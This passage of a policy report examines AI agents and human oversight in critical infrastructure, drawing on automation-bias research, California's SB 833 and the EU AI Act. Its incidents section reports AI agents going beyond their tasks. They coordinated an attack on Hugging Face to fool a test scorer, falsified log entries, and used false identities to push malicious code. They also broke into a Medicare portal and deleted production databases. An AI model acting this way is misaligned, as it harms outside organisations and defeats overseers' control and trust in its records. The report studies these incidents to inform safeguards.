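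The agencies' guidance does not define "low-risk", and a task's name does not reliably show how risky it is. Scheduling inspections sounds harmless, but a maintenance agent doing it could cancel the wrong one. The agencies partly address this by recommending that operators classify individual actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. Under such a scheme, the maintenance agent could bring an inspection forward by itself but could not cancel one without approval.

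The agencies acknowledge that many existing security tests for agents give different results after small changes in wording and only partly represent real conditions. They warn that these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They still recommend that organisations start with small tasks, assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put reversibility ahead of efficiency, whereas an advocate of a bar would keep agents out until validation improves. They also want organisations to manage AI risks within their existing cyber security frameworks, which gives little support to a separate legal regime for agents.

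### Agents that exceeded their tasks in 2026

In three incidents in mid-2026, AI agents acted against outside organisations without being instructed to. The largest involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine the incident.

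METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that faults in the test had made impossible. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

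The agents made the same mistake at the same time, and they also cooperated. Within a few hours, more than 50 had begun exchanging messages, and one came to coordinate much of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received tasks that traced back to the coordinator's assignments. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their own tasks but took part anyway. Together, the agents achieved results that none could have achieved alone, so testing a single copy of a model would not have revealed everything that hundreds of copies could do.

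Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although always on a small scale. An accident investigator at a utility would depend on such records, so the six agencies' advice to deny agents write access to logs is very important. METR's findings are limited because its staff had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and because a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was withheld beyond what the report notes.

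The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in its own evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran seven models on simulated computer networks, 122 times in all. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one run. The behaviour appeared in roughly a fifth of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are a poor guide to other settings, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

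In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several attempts failed only narrowly, and only because people were alert. The actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

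AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber attacks. None of the agents broke out of its test environment. Nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. This does not fully explain their behaviour, because some agents acted the same way even when they had everything they needed. AISI says it does not yet know how far the agents' reasoning treated the targets as part of a fictional test.

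The incident on an Australian government website is closer to ordinary work, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes the activity as part of a training exercise.

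Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers. Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

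The slow response would have been far more serious at a utility. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. Its email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it the following afternoon, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office learned of it. The government's systems had not detected the breach.

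All three incidents happened during tests or training, not while an agent was operating a utility, and in the British and Australian cases the agents ran without some of their usual safeguards. The incidents prove that current agents can go well beyond their tasks, but not how often deployed agents would. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That count doesn't give a rate either, because it doesn't include the total number of runs. OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a review that covered billions of runs, according to Information Age. Even if a serious breach happened only once in 100 million tasks, a thousand utilities that each gave agents 100,000 tasks a year would together see about one breach a year.

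### Outages at cloud operators

Cloud companies run large physical systems around the clock and adopted agents early, so their outages are the closest evidence on how agents perform in operations. The best-known case occurred at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers had let an AI coding tool called Kiro make certain changes, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a system customers use was down for 13 hours.

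Amazon rejects this explanation. It attributes the interruption to "user error", in this case a role with misconfigured access rights, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also says that the incident affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems. *What really caused that AWS outage in December*, a February 2026 column, says that AWS has since confirmed that its AI system made the deletion.

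The two accounts are compatible, because the agent may have chosen a destructive action that excessive permissions allowed it to carry out. Amazon's explanation fits the privilege risk described by the agencies, and it supports tightening agents' permissions more than barring them. But it does not show that an engineer with the same permissions would have chosen to delete the environment. The Decoder reported that Amazon told the Financial Times it had no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools.

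Amazon's retail website had several severe outages in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept millions of customers from checking out. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to changes made with generative AI. Amazon says that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools and that its root cause was an engineer's action, not faulty AI-written code. If so, the case illustrates a risk of decision support, which a ban on agents would not address.

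The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and erased the main database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, which was then down for 30 hours. The entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, so its details may be unreliable. If the deletion did take nine seconds, nobody watching the agent could have intervened in time, and only restricting its access or keeping a backup it couldn't reach would have helped.

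The largest disruptions of the year had causes other than AI agents. In November 2026, Microsoft's office services failed worldwide for more than 24 hours, and a day later the US aviation regulator halted departures across the country. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a latent software defect and ruled out AI agents. The head of the aviation regulator said investigators had found "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in a telecommunications failure that contributed to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major cloud outages primarily to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Agents still do only part of the work in these companies, so these cases do not establish that agents are safer per task.

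Agents could also make an ordinary outage worse. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again* points out that when a service returns, an agent may repeat a task even though it is unclear whether the first attempt succeeded. The maintenance agent might then order a transformer twice, or restart an update that had already finished. After a regional blackout, many agents would reconnect and could repeat their unfinished tasks at about the same time. The article recommends that agents prepare work after an outage but take no consequential action until a person has checked what was completed.

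### The case for allowing agents

Some supporters of AI agents argue that barring them would leave utilities open to attack. In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, cites a report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. It found that the average time intruders take to gain access to a network and start moving through it fell below 30 minutes in 2025, with the fastest cases taking seconds. Defenders often need days to detect an intrusion. Ewbank also cites a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the agent doing most of the work. Booz Allen sells defensive agents, so it has an interest in such figures, but whatever the exact numbers, a person who must approve every countermeasure cannot keep up with an attack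 that spreads in seconds.

Companies have begun to defend themselves with AI. A headline listed in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* says that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 model against the attack by OpenAI's agents. The headline does not say whether the model acted on its own or advised people who responded to the attack.

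That distinction matters because a fast response requires only that a system act without approval, not that it choose its own sub-goals. A fixed rule can suspend an account that starts copying files to a hundred computers, just as a relay trips on excess current. Fixed rules work less well against an attacker who keeps changing methods. An agent could help there by working out which of several hundred alerts belong to the same intrusion and then proposing a response. If the agent took one minute and an analyst took ten to approve its proposal, together they would be faster than the average intruder in Booz Allen's figures but slower than the fastest. For the fastest intruders, a utility could authorise a few actions in advance, such as isolating an office computer.

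Automated defence is more dangerous in OT than on office networks. If it cuts off a suspicious laptop, someone loses an hour's work, but cutting off a pump's controller could interrupt the water supply. An attacker who knew about the defence might trigger it on purpose so that the utility's own software does the damage. Speed is therefore a good reason to exempt limited defensive actions on office networks, but a weaker reason to give agents control of the plant.

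A broader objection is that operators can confine agents to narrow tools. If the maintenance agent could only read records and propose inspection dates, engineers *could* list its actions in advance, and a successful prompt injection would achieve little. The guidance recommends approved lists of tools but warns that incomplete or outdated lists can give agents more access than anyone intended. The year's incidents offer mixed evidence about confinement. AISI's agents stayed inside the environment its staff had built for them and did their damage through an internet connection they were meant to have. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but were not. Confinement also makes an agent less useful, so a utility that confined one tightly enough might find that ordinary scheduling software worked as well. The agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive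 tasks, including dropping tasks that are not worth doing.

People exceed their authority too. In 2000, Vitek Boden, who had worked for the firm that installed a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, sent it unauthorised commands and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. Utilities still employ people, but they limit what each employee can reach, keep records and dismiss or prosecute offenders. Defenders of agents want to treat software in a similar way. Ewbank takes roughly this position. She asks for mandatory minimum rules on agents in critical infrastructure rather than a ban. These would include protection against prompt injection, a way for people to override consequential decisions, a log of every autonomous action and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent.

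AI agents differ from employees in how many can act together and in whether punishment deters them. Boden acted alone, while about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days. A court jailed Boden, and the prospect of prison presumably deters others. It cannot deter a model, though it might deter the company that runs one. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters after the Medicare incident that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised computer access, according to Cyprus Mail. Such offences usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a company whose agent did something nobody there had asked for.

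## What human oversight requires in practice

Many proposals for controlling AI in infrastructure, including the restriction discussed in London, rely on a person to stop bad actions. The protection this gives depends on what the person can see, how long she has, and what she can do if she refuses.

### Before, during and after an action

Approval before action puts a person in the loop. If a pump controller proposes raising the set-point from 4 to 4.8 bar, it stays at 4 until an operator agrees. Under supervision, a person on the loop watches the controller and can override it, but the controller acts without waiting for approval. In a review afterwards, an engineer examines the previous night's set-points. This is too late to prevent a main from bursting that night, but the engineer can stop the controller from repeating the mistake.

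If the operator is away from her desk, a controller that needs her approval stops adjusting the pumps, while a supervised controller keeps adjusting them unchecked. Requiring approval is therefore safer when waiting does no harm, as with a switching order for planned work, but it can be more dangerous during a fire, when a tank is emptying and the pumps have to respond.

Each form of oversight needs the same five things, but in different versions:

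| Condition | Approval before action | Supervision | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The proposal, its likely effects, and evidence from a source other than the AI | Live readings, and an alarm when something departs from normal | A complete log that the AI cannot alter |
| Time | Enough to check each proposal before the delay does harm | Enough to notice, diagnose and intervene | Enough to finish before the AI repeats the action |
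| Competence | Ability to judge a proposal | Ability to run the plant without the AI | Ability to reconstruct what happened |
| Authority | Freedom to refuse without penalty | Freedom to stop the system without asking first | Power to change the system or withdraw it |
| Working alternative | A safe course if she refuses | Manual or conventional control, ready at once | Another way to do the job while engineers correct the system |

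An operator who checks an AI's proposal against information displayed by the same AI has no independent evidence. CISA suggests training staff to validate AI output with other instruments, such as vibration and temperature sensors, and with their own senses.

In the 3.10 incident at the water plant, the operator had an override button, pumps she could run by hand, and about 28 minutes between noticing the change and the pipe bursting. But if her display showed neither the controller's goal nor the pipe's condition, she had no reason to intervene.

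### Human time and control time

A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a signal she is expecting, but she needs far longer to understand the state of a plant. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching an automatic plant lacks that feel when it fails, so any quick decision she makes is based on very little information. German nuclear standards allow for this by requiring safety systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action.

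Many control tasks leave much less time than that:

| Control task | Time available | Example system | Can a person approve each action in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a fault on a 400-kilovolt connection | 80 milliseconds | Protective relay | No |
| Braking for an obstacle | A few seconds | Train camera on a driverless line | No |
| Containing a fall in grid frequency | 30 seconds to reach full response | None of the six | No |
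| Adjusting a pump's set-point | A few minutes | Pump controller | Usually, but probably not for a whole shift |
| Dispatching power stations | 5 minutes in real time; hours for tomorrow's schedule | Load forecaster | Yes, for tomorrow's schedule |
| Issuing a switching order | Hours or days before the crew starts | Switching assistant | Yes |
| Planning maintenance | Days or weeks | Maintenance agent | Yes, if the agent waits |

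Great Britain's standard for clearing such faults is 80 milliseconds, the European Union's limit for frequency reserves on the continental grid is 30 seconds, and California's grid operator issues real-time dispatch instructions every five minutes. For maintenance, CISA gives the example of a model that should detect likely generator failures 30 days ahead.

If a remote controller took five seconds to look at the picture and agree to brake, a driverless train travelling at 80 km/h would run another 110 metres. Bainbridge's rule is that if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. In the Iberian blackout, operators had about 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation, too little time to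 connect the remaining shunt reactors by hand. A law that required human approval for every automatic voltage adjustment would make more equipment depend on operators who have too little time to act.

People can still make the important decision in advance. Engineers approve a relay's threshold months before the relay trips. Similarly, an operator could approve a pumping plan for the next six hours and let the controller make small adjustments within it, instead of making dozens of hurried decisions during that time. This works only if the limits on those adjustments are enforced automatically.

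Operators need warning of a fault as well as time to respond, and automatic control can hide a fault as it develops. Suppose a water main starts to leak slowly. The controller speeds up the pumps to hold the pressure, so the reading stays at 4 bar until the pumps reach full speed and the pressure collapses. Bainbridge called this camouflage and recommended that the automatic equipment also monitor what it controls for unusual movements. At the water plant, it could sound an alarm when the pumps work harder than demand requires. CISA similarly warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends requiring a person's decision when a safety threshold is reached, sensors disagree or the system changes state.

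### Attention and skill

Bainbridge's main argument is that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of the rest, usually monitoring and handling emergencies. Citing laboratory studies from around 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Twenty years later, FirstEnergy's operators took more than an hour to notice that their alarm had stopped working. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

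Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a computer that a company installed because it makes better decisions than the person. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time, and so can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator has to follow the details, the computer must use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even when others would be more efficient. Bainbridge's paper is an argument that draws on earlier research and includes no experiment of her own.

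Later experiments measured how badly people monitor automation. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught 33% of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they caught 82%. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to having several tasks compete for an operator's attention. Control room operators usually have competing tasks too, and the reliability of their equipment is usually constant.

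Automation bias is the tendency to miss problems that a machine does not flag and to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both errors in a 1999 flight simulation. When an automated aid did not flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are also susceptible and that training or instructions do not prevent the bias.

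A 2025 trial suggests that being free to reject a language model's advice does not fully protect doctors from its errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from a model, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, and the planted errors were far more frequent than a good model's would be.

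Rarer errors can be harder to catch. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As an AI system becomes more accurate, its human reviewer may therefore miss a larger share of its errors, although fewer errors may still get through overall.

Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of watching a machine, the experienced operator may have become inexperienced again, and she will have to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in four Polish clinics found something similar. Before the clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious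 growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

Human oversight also depends on how much work each operator has, and engineers already set limits on this for alarms. ISA-18.2, a widely used standard for process plants, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable for one operator, and about two as the most an operator can manage. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms. The ISA-18.2 limits come mainly from industrial experience, and approving a proposal is a different task from answering an alarm. But if the two tasks are about equally demanding, a pump controller that needed approval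 every five minutes would by itself bring an operator to the limit.

According to slides hosted by NASA, the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails, because the people in charge have lost track of the situation. The remedy proposed in the slides is transparency. Seeing what the system is doing and about to do might help operators, but explanations can also increase their trust in a wrong recommendation.

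### Where oversight fails and where it helps

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reading it. The seven policies requiring meaningful involvement did not define it precisely, but they implied that reviewers must understand the algorithm, be able to disagree with it and not rely on it too much.

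Green found little evidence that people can do what oversight requires of them. Police in London who tested live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, typically for the worse, detaining more people and sometimes treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green concluded that oversight rules can make matters worse. They create a false sense of security, so agencies adopt faulty tools more readily, and they let vendors and managers blame the employee who approved the decision.

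Most of Green's evidence concerns judgements about people, and it may take years to learn whether those judgements were right. A control-room operator often learns within minutes whether the pressure has recovered, which should help her judge how far to trust the AI. She can also check the AI against physical measurements, whereas a judge cannot measure whether a defendant will reoffend. Green's criticism applies more strongly to rare emergencies, where operators get almost no feedback.

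Green himself cites a case in which oversight worked. Call screeners at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software that scored the risk to each child. A fault made some scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one. The staff had information of their own, including the caller's account and the family's records.

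In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI marked suspicious areas on each scan and decided whether one or two radiologists should read it. With this help, radiologists detected 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without AI, with 44% less reading and about the same rate of false alarms, according to results published in 2025. The radiologists using AI could examine every image themselves, had time to do so and could order another test. But the trial compared them with radiologists working without AI, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors they caught.

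The AISI incident of July 2026 provides evidence both for and against relying on human oversight. The maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code had authority over the project and lost nothing by refusing. AISI's own staff had a working off switch but no adequate warning for about three days, so an agent with access to a plant could have done damage long before they used the switch.

### Four hundred proposals in a shift

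A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose an AI system proposes 400 changes during a 12-hour shift and one person must approve each of them. She has 1.8 minutes per proposal, without breaks or other duties. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, she will see four wrong ones, and if she catches 60% of them, 1.6 errors pass on average. With w wrong proposals and an independent chance c of catching each, the chance that at least one passes is

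1 − cʷ

If a human reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each wrong proposal and sees four wrong proposals per shift, the chance of approving at least one in a shift is 87%. If the number of wrong proposals varies randomly around four from shift to shift, the chance is 80%. With two shifts a day, reviewers would approve about 1,170 wrong proposals a year.

| What changes | Wrong proposals | Average number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
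|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1.6 | 87% |
| A second reviewer also catches 60%, independently | 4 | 0.64 | 50% |
| One reviewer catches 90% | 4 | 0.4 | 34% |
| The AI is wrong 0.25% of the time | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |
| The AI makes 100 proposals, and the reviewer catches 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |

Cutting the number of proposals reduces errors and gives the reviewer 7.2 minutes for each proposal. A better reviewer alone is not enough, because with four wrong proposals she would have to catch 98.7% of errors to bring the chance of missing at least one below 5%. The benefit of a more accurate AI may be smaller than in the table if rarer errors are harder to notice. If her detection rate fell from 60% to 40% as the error rate fell to 0.25%, an error would pass in 60% of shifts instead of 40%.

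A second reviewer helps only if she checks independently. If she approves a proposal because a colleague already has, she adds nothing. If all four errors in a shift come from the same faulty sensor, and the reviewer either recognises the pattern and stops them all or misses it and passes them all, the average that pass is still 1.6 per shift, but none pass in 60% of shifts and all four pass in the other 40%. For a grid that can survive one bad command but not four at once, that could be worse than the same number of errors spread more evenly across shifts.

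Wrongly rejected proposals matter as well. If the reviewer rejects 5% of the 396 correct proposals, she turns down about 20 of them along with 2.4 bad ones, so only about one rejection in nine is justified. Her managers may soon press her to approve more. CISA recommends that operators find out how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, and the same comparison is useful for the system's human reviewers.

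The most effective change may be to require approval only for proposals that could do serious or irreversible harm. If only 40 of the 400 proposals fit that description, the reviewer would have 18 minutes for each. If she caught 90% of the errors, an average of 0.04 per shift would pass, or about one every 25 shifts. The other 360 proposals would still contain 3.6 errors per shift, so the utility would need good grounds for calling them harmless, and automatic limits to keep them so.

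### California's SB 833

In 2025 and 2026, California's legislature considered SB 833, a bill that would have required both human supervision of AI systems and prior approval of their actions. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, a year before SB 1011, his bill on gas and electricity companies. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 833*, the first version only stated an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. The final version, from July 2025, required a person to monitor each covered AI system in real time and to review and approve any plan or action before the system executed it. McNerney's office said in a press release, *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, that the bill would be the first such law in the nation if enacted.

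The bill listed many sectors, including energy, water, dams, transport and finance, but it applied only to state agencies. It would cover the pump controller if California's Department of Water Resources installed it on one of its aqueducts, but not if a city waterworks did. Any AI that a private electricity company used to run its own network would also be exempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists AI that state bodies already use, such as software that adjusts traffic signals to current traffic and cameras that detect wildfires. It also lists forecasting tools at the California Independent System Operator, the non-profit corporation that manages the high-voltage grid. The bill might not have applied to that operator because it is a corporation rather than a state agency.

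Nobody voted against the bill itself. It passed two Senate committees 12–0 and 6–0, the full Senate 37–0 on 3 June 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee 15–0 on 16 July. Technology trade associations, bankers and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, but the privacy committee thought McNerney had resolved their main concern by agreeing to remove a duty to report AI incidents.

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The committee's analysis estimated that the state's Department of Technology would need $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that, mainly for training and tracking. The cost across all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to need six new staff. The committee postponed its decision in August 2025 and held the bill on 13 August 2026. This ended the bill's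 chances, because the two-year session's deadline for passing bills was 31 August. By then, the bill's compliance date of 1 July 2026 had passed.

The final text contained a large exception. If an agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency had to review the system's actions periodically instead. The privacy committee welcomed this as flexibility to suit each agency's circumstances.

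Some exception was necessary because nobody can approve each change to a traffic signal as cars arrive. But this one applied when waiting for approval would disrupt the *AI system*, whether or not the delay would harm the public. Waiting disrupts almost any system designed to act on its own. An agency could invoke the exception for the pump controller because it acts every few minutes, and for the maintenance agent because it would save little time if it waited at every step. Approval would remain compulsory mainly for systems like the switching assistant, whose output a person must approve anyway.

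The agency would also have decided for itself whether the exception applied. The employee who ran the oversight mechanism could make that decision and would carry out the annual assessment of the agency's compliance. A summary would go to the Department of Technology, which had no stated power to reject it. A survey by that department gives reason to doubt such self-assessment. All 198 state bodies that responded reported having no high-risk automated decision systems, and the privacy committee found this hard to reconcile with how widely those bodies use AI.

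An earlier version of the bill had a narrower exemption, which covered only existing automated systems that were critical to state infrastructure, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. But that exemption removed both the approval and real-time monitoring duties, whereas the final version's removed only approval. A state pumping station that used the final exemption would still need someone watching the controller. The bill set no limit on how long one person could watch or how many systems they could watch at once, and no minimum frequency for the periodic review. Nor would it have required an agency to show that its human overseer could catch problems.

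### A duty that an inspector could test

Green would move the burden of proof to the organisation that wants to use the algorithm. It would have to justify the choice in writing, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the system. Publishing the weaknesses of a plant's oversight could help attackers, so a regulator might have to review some of the evidence in private. The required evidence could cover things an inspector can count, which would make the requirement easier to enforce than the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for.

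A staffing rule would set a maximum number of decisions per reviewer and a minimum time for each, based on trials with the plant's own staff. If a proper check of one proposal takes six minutes, 400 proposals take 40 hours. Checking them all in one 12-hour shift would require four people who do nothing else, or seven who each spend half the shift on other duties. Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests that staff who only watch a quiet screen should rotate frequently, and that the plant should also have alarms that do not depend on them.

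The utility could measure detection rates by having trainers plant wrong proposals among the real ones. The trainers would record which ones the reviewer caught and block any she approved from reaching the equipment. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. A reviewer would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row, or 45 out of 46, to show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of a given type of error. The planted errors have to be about as rare and as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate her detection rate. At one per shift, the test would take at least 29 shifts. Staff should know that the utility plants errors, though not when, because Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would destroy the operator's trust in it.

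Drills would test whether people can intervene. In an unannounced drill, the utility could freeze a simulated pressure sensor and time how long the operator takes to notice, diagnose the fault and take control. The utility would pass only if the slowest acceptable response still left a margin before the main would burst. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She considered it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. Operators of the most reliable automated plants may need the most training because they get the least practice from real failures.

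Manual fallback needs a separate test. CISA recommends setting performance and safety thresholds at which a plant reverts to systems without AI, and keeping a way to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. An inspector could ask the water plant to switch off its learned controller on an ordinary day and keep pressures and tank levels within limits for a full shift with the staff on duty. She could then repeat the exercise on a simulator, adding a fire and a burst main. To test fallback for the maintenance agent, the utility would have to produce the week's inspection schedule without the agent, from records it cannot alter.

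The duty would also have to specify what a utility must do if it fails the test. A utility whose reviewers catch only 60% of planted errors could reduce the number of proposals they review, add staff or limit the AI to changes that would do little harm. If it can do none of these, it would have to withdraw the AI's authority to act until the reviewers pass.

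## What AI laws and official guidance now demand

None of the main AI laws requires a utility to use planted errors or unannounced drills to prove that its reviewers can catch an AI system's mistakes. No major jurisdiction appears to bar opaque or agentic AI from critical infrastructure either. The EU's AI Act has the most demanding binding rules, but they cover only some infrastructure AI and will not apply to it until December 2027 at the earliest. South Korea and the US state of Montana impose lighter duties. CISA and its partner agencies offer the most specific advice on AI in plant controls, but it is voluntary.

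The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends the prohibitions to systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026. None of the prohibitions concerns the control of power, water or transport.

### Which infrastructure AI the EU covers

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. It is also normally high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive applications.

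Point 2 of Annex III covers AI intended as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. An AI system that is not a safety component falls outside this entry, however opaque or autonomous it is.

The July amendment redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. But according to recital 7, in the amendment's explanatory preamble, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) determines the intended purpose. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience have no safety function, according to the same recital.

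The pump controller shows how these passages conflict. Its purpose is to maintain supply at the lowest energy cost, which sounds like optimisation, but its failure could burst a main. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but not to override it, so the vendor could not safely rely on recital 7 alone. An older recital, from 2024, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are *not necessary* for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, the Act would cover a pressure alarm beside the pumps more clearly than the software that runs them.

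The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

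The draft would narrow the infrastructure entry, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). To count as a safety component, a system would have to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the organisation using it would have to be a "critical entity" designated by its government under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk in one city and unregulated in another, if only the first city's waterworks has been designated. A utility does not have to tell its supplier whether it has been designated, but it can write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents.

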